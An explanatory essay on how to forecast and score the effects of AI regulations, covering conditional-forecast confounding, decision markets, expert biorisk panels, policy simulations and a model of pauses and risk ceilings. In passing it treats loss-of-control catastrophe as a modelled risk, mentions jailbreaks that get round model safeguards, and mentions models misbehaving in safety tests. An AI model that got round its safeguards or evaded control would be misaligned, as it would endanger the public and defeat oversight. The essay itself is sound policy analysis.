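The effect of a rule is a quantity, and a good forecast of it is a range. Take the invented rule that prevents between 40 and 120 of the 400 serious injuries that AI-guided machinery would otherwise cause, and suppose the officials are 80% sure of that range. One proper score for an 80% range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. If a later study finds that the rule prevented 25 injuries, the officials score 230:

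| Forecast | Width | Distance outside the range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 120 | 80 | 15 | 230 |
| 0 to 400 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 70 to 90 | 20 | 45 | 470 |

Lower is better here too, so the officials beat both a forecaster who avoided any commitment and one who was much too sure.

The study's result is also an estimate. Suppose officials predict 80 prevented injuries, critics predict 20, and the truth is 80. If the study's typical error is 30, its result will be closer to the critics' number about 16% of the time. The study's error adds the same amount on average to both sides' squared errors (30² = 900), so it favours neither side in the long run. With ten independent studies of similar rules, the critics would have the better overall score less than once in a thousand times. More studies don't help if they all err in the same direction, for instance because every new rule makes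 firms report more injuries.

### Why a helpful law can look harmful

Most forecasting questions about policy have the form "If the law passes, how likely is an incident?" The answer is a conditional forecast, which can be accurate yet completely misleading about the law's effects.

Suppose 20% of years bring an AI scare, such as a near miss that makes headlines. Laws pass in 80% of scare years and 10% of other years. Without a law, the risk of a serious incident is 40% in a scare year and 5% in any other year, and a law halves it. Over 1,000 such years, the averages are:

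| | Years | Incidents | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scare, law | 160 | 32 | 20% |
| Scare, no law | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| No scare, law | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| No scare, no law | 720 | 36 | 5% |
| **All years with a law** | 240 | 34 | 14% |
| **All years without a law** | 760 | 52 | 7% |

Incidents are twice as common after a law passes as when none does, because laws tend to pass when the danger is already high. A forecaster who puts the risk of an incident at 14% with a law and 7% without one will get the best possible Brier score. A minister who reads the difference as the law's effect will conclude that the law doubles the risk, but passing a law every year would actually cut the risk from 12% to 6%.

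Medicine has the same problem. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight points out in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also thinner and richer and smoke less, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk only a little, if at all.

### Asking for the effect instead

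The simplest remedy is to ask forecasters directly how much the law will reduce the risk, and to name in advance the study that will measure the reduction. Their forecasts can be scored only if someone carries out the study.

Forecasters can also estimate the risk with and without a law while holding the other causes of that risk fixed. In the example, they would estimate both risks for a scare year and both for a quiet year. Weighting these four numbers by how common scares are gives the true 12% and 6%. But this corrects only for causes the question writers thought of. If laws also tend to pass when a new and riskier model is about to appear, the estimates will still be misleading.

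Randomising decisions would help separate a law's effects from those of all other causes. If a legislature decided by lottery, scares would be as common in years with a law as in years without one. Few parliaments would agree to that, so the economist Robin Hanson suggests something less drastic in *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. An organisation would randomly reject 5% of the changes it had decided to adopt.

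In the example, the legislature wants a law in 240 of the 1,000 years, and the lottery would reject 12 of those laws. The risk would be 28% in those 12 years and 14% in years when the law went ahead, which correctly shows that the law halves the risk. As a commenter on the post noticed, the question must ask specifically about random rejections. If it asks only what happens "if no law passes", the 12 years are averaged with the 760 lower-risk years when the legislature doesn't want a law, and the answer is still about 7%.

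A legislature that passes one such law every four years would reject one about every 80 years. The method is therefore better suited to frequent decisions, such as which firms to inspect or which regions start a new scheme first.

A lottery can also determine which forecasts to check. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project in which people predicted whether researchers could repeat published results, although nobody could afford to repeat them all. One simple design gives each study a 5% chance of being repeated and multiplies the payoff by 20 if it is, so forecasters have a reason to think about every study. A government could similarly pick one AI rule in 20 at random for a thorough evaluation.

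### Markets that would choose the policy

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so the price is roughly the probability that traders give it. A decision market has one such market for each option and refunds trades on the options that aren't chosen. Under futarchy, Hanson's proposal to govern this way, a government would adopt the policies that traders expect to do best on goals that voters have agreed on.

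The problem with scares also affects these markets, because each price is a conditional forecast. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection in 2015. Dynomight argues that the problem remains even if the market itself makes the decision, using an example with two coins. A trader is sure that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The market will flip whichever coin has the higher price and pay out if it lands heads.

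Coin A is the better choice, but the trader should pay more for B. Other traders may find out before the market closes whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands tails, its price will fall, A will be chosen, and the trader will get a refund. If it always lands heads, the trader wins. In the same way, an untested AI rule could be chosen over one with a modest, well-understood effect.

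Hanson accepts that the bias exists but thinks it is seldom serious. It arises only when decision-makers know something that prices don't reflect, so he recommends that they trade in the market themselves and that everyone know exactly when the decision will be made. His later reply on Overcoming Bias, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, adds that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. These conditions are realistic for a company choosing between two products but much less so for AI policy, where ministers may have secret intelligence that they could hardly bet on.

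Traders may also want the wrong option to win. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that, in some decision markets, a fully informed trader can profit by causing a worse decision. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), a decision rule that always picks the option with the highest forecast does not always reward honest forecasts, whereas a partly random rule can. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, which is about digital tokens, describes ways a proposer could raise a proposal's price without improving it, and concludes that human reviewers are still necessary. An AI company that stood to lose billions from a rule would have a strong reason to manipulate prices in a small market. None of these works tests a market on an AI rule.

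### What forecasting panels have asked about AI

Panels avoid these problems because their forecasts don't depend on how much money anyone bets. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, runs several of the best-documented panels. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI researchers, economists, policy specialists, members of the public and 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts).

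The panel has asked whether regulation will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

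The panel also asked how harm depends on the pace of AI progress. Experts expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives similar conditional forecasts for growth and jobs. Because the FBI publishes its figure every year, the panel could just as easily ask about losses with and without a particular rule.

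Questions about safeguards are closer to forecasts of a law's effects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks with and without "pragmatic" efforts to reduce them. The experts expected less severe harm from all 24 with the efforts, but even then gave some risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, a 12% chance of a catastrophic outcome. They rated both cases, as a causal forecast requires, but the survey didn't ask about a particular law.

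The closest to a forecast of a rule's effect comes from Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary, gives the median expert's chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028:

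- 0.3% as a starting estimate;
- 1.25% if AI allowed half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus;
- 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

The experts thus expected the package to remove about two thirds of the risk. Their forecast has an outcome, a baseline, an effect size and a date, which is more than the AI Act's assessment offers on safety. But the law was hypothetical, and the experts rated it together with the companies' own measures, so nobody can tell how much of the reduction they credited to the law. They may also have imagined that countries with such a law would be more careful in other ways.

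Nobody could score the forecast on the outcome either, because ten years without such an epidemic would be likely at both the higher risk (88%) and the lower one (96%).

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, hosts many questions about AI milestones and laws. It also hosts paired questions for conditional forecasts, in which forecasters estimate the chance of one event if another does or doesn't happen. None of these panels and surveys included a question about how much an actual AI rule would reduce harm.

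### How the resolved questions came out

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's abilities. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and subject experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025, which gives those forecasts Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. In the biosecurity study, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. The institute's memo on the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

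The forecasters made the opposite mistake about AI's practical effect. A nonprofit called Active Site randomly divided 153 novices into two groups for eight weeks of laboratory work. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people before the trial to predict how many novices in each group would complete three core tasks.

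| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

Superforecasters predicted both success rates far more accurately than virologists did, but they were only slightly more accurate on the difference between the rates, which is the causal effect. Evaluators should score the effect separately from the success rates, because a person can misjudge how hard a task is and still have a reasonable idea of how much a tool helps.

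The trial was also fairly small, so if the groups were about equal in size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −9 to +6 points. The superforecasters' +8 is just outside that range, and the overall +15 is well outside it.

This is the best evidence so far on how well people predict causal effects of AI, and it transfers easily to policy. A regulator could run a randomised trial of, say, labels on AI-generated videos and ask a panel to predict the result. Economists already collect such predictions on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post studies before they know the results. When DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academics to predict an experiment on what motivates people to work, the average prediction was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones, which is a good reason to ask a group rather than one official.

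The wording of a question matters as much as who answers it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction because one question asked panelists to predict each other's answers, but the institute reported the results as probabilities of the event.

### Simulated policies

A simulation can compare thousands of policies, more than any panel would have time to discuss. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) started with short stories about harms from AI in the media, such as political manipulation. A language model rewrote each story as if certain measures were in force. In a separate prompt, a model rated how severe and widespread the harm was in the new version. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates, then searched for good sets of measures. There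 were about two billion possible sets for political manipulation alone.

When harm, cost and public support counted equally, the search usually chose one or two measures, and severity fell by 1.28 points on a five-point scale. When only harm counted, it chose 11 measures on average, and severity fell by 1.76 points.

These numbers show how much less severe a reader would find the story. Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived harm, not actual harm, and they offer the method as a way to pick options for closer study. The model that rewrites the story also sets how well the policy measures work, which is what a forecast is supposed to find out. Human raters of an earlier set of stories hardly agreed with one another (0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), though the model's ratings matched the averages of a larger group much better.

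Researchers could test the method on old rules by checking whether it gives higher scores to those that later studies found effective. They would need to use rules whose results the language model had not read about in training. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) uses language models only to measure how strongly a bill stresses goals such as safety or competition, and doesn't try to estimate whether the bill would work.

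Assumptions are more explicit in economic models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, and finds that a minimum safety standard raises spending on safety. In this model, a strict standard also cuts profits and may drive the provider out of the market. Laufer and colleagues had earlier found that a weak standard could lower safety spending, using a model with a single customer firm and a different cost formula. Both models are internally consistent, so choosing between them requires data. Regulators could collect it by recording what providers and their customers spend on safety before and after a mild standard takes effect.

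### Pauses, risk ceilings and safety floors

The most detailed model concerns proposals to slow down the most advanced AI. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, imagines a lab that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. The monthly risk of losing control of AI comes from running the current model and from building a stronger one. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both:

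monthly risk = (risk from the current model + risk from the next step) × *e*^(−safety knowledge)

The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios. It assumes that full-speed development would take 18 months to get from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

Suppose a regulator promises to cap the combined risk from all labs at about 5% a month and to cause no more than 12 months of delay. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so the lab needs safety knowledge of ln 57 ≈ 4.05. At Gan's central value for the productivity of safety research, a lab that put all its computing power into safety would gain about 0.236 a month, so it would need 17.2 of the 30 months it has. If safety research is less than 17.2 ÷ 30 = 57% as productive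 as Gan's central value, the regulator can't keep both promises under any policy.

At 69%, one policy can. Under that policy, the lab does only safety research for a year and then follows its original development schedule a year late. The chance of catastrophe is then 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

Other rules fix how the lab uses its computing power and leave the risk to vary. The table shows what each would do if safety research achieved nothing:

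| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 12-month pause at the start | 4.7 points lower |
| 12-month pause beginning after month 13 | Higher |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 5.4 points higher |
| Minimum share for safety research, taken from customers | None |

Slower development adds danger in this case because the lab spends more time running dangerous models. An early pause helps because computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so the lab later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. A ceiling would stop the lab from ever building the final model. These results change completely if safety research is productive. Across ten versions of the model, minimum shares for customers and safety research lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points.

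The model's predictions thus depend on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan derived its central value from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a regime of outside risk assessment would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The model therefore uses a guess about one policy's effect to predict the effects of others. Gan openly calls the inputs judgments, not estimates.

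A lab could begin to test Gan's central value, which implies that ordinary safety research halves the risk from a given model about every eight months. It could apply its current safety methods and those of eight months ago to separate copies of the same model, then compare how often each copy misbehaves in tests. If the newer methods cut failures by only 20%, the productivity of safety research would be about a third of Gan's value, too low for both promises to be kept. Test failures are not catastrophes, so the result would be only a rough measurement, but the current value is a guess.

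### What a published forecast would contain

A forecast attached to an AI rule could fit on one page. The entries below are for the invented machinery rule:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Text of the rule | The version adopted, with the forecast revised after every major amendment |
| Outcome and source | Serious injuries from AI-guided machinery in EU workplaces, from national accident registers |
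| Baseline for 2030 | 400 injuries, with an 80% range of 250 to 600 |
| Effect in 2030 | 80 fewer injuries, with an 80% range of 40 to 120 |
| Steps behind the effect | The rule covers 80% of injuries, firms comply in 70% of those cases, and the measure prevents 36% of the injuries it reaches |
| Assumptions | 200 inspectors; no more than twice as many machines as today |
| Early indicator | In 2029, 70% of inspected machines stop in time for a person |
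| Later estimate | An independent institute compares covered and exempt machines and reports in 2032, with a typical error of about 30 injuries |
| Outside view | The median and range of a panel that has no stake in the rule |

The steps let an evaluator see which part went wrong. If the rule prevents only 40 injuries, half as many firms may have complied as expected, or the measure may be half as effective as expected. Inspectors can fix the first problem but not the second.

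The page should state the baseline and the effect separately, so that an evaluator can score each one. It should carry a date and stay unchanged in a public register, with revisions added underneath. Where publication would help an adversary, as with chip controls, auditors could hold a sealed copy.

When a law's main purpose is to prevent events that may never happen, as with California's SB 53, officials could forecast intermediate results. They might predict how many reported incidents will lead a developer to change a model within 90 days, compared with how many would have done so without the law. Officials should state alongside the forecast that it does not predict safety itself.

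### Shaded numbers, lawsuits and gamed indicators

Officials who want a rule adopted have a reason to exaggerate its benefits, as the record of American agencies suggests. A proper score won't fix this by itself, because the exaggeration helps get the rule adopted now, while the bad score comes years later, when the official may have another job.

Outside forecasters are a better safeguard, as long as they don't work for the agency or the companies it regulates. Publishing each agency's past scores would also help, once the agency has enough scored forecasts about AI rules.

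Lawsuits are a more serious worry in the United States, where companies often ask courts to strike down regulations. In 2011 a federal appeals court threw out a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on shareholders' nominations of directors because the agency had not properly assessed its economic effects. Agencies may reasonably fear that opponents will attack any number they publish, but leaving numbers out is also risky, since the court criticised the Commission for failing to quantify costs. A range published with its evidence is easier to defend than a single figure. Congress could also bar courts from striking down a rule because its forecast later proved wrong, since otherwise the most honest agencies would run the greatest risk.

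Companies can game an indicator that has consequences for them, as they can game safety tests. Officials can also game it, by choosing a definition of "incident" that suits the forecast after results start to come in. The page should therefore define "incident" in advance and use outcome data from a source neither side controls, such as hospital or insurance records. No fines or bonuses should depend on the early indicator.

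A forecast may also change the outcome it predicts. If officials predict that only half of firms will comply, a minister may respond by hiring more inspectors. If 80% then comply, the forecast will look wrong. The page lists the number of inspectors for this reason. An evaluator who finds 400 inspectors instead of the listed 200 should, before showing the forecasters the result, ask what they would have predicted with 400.
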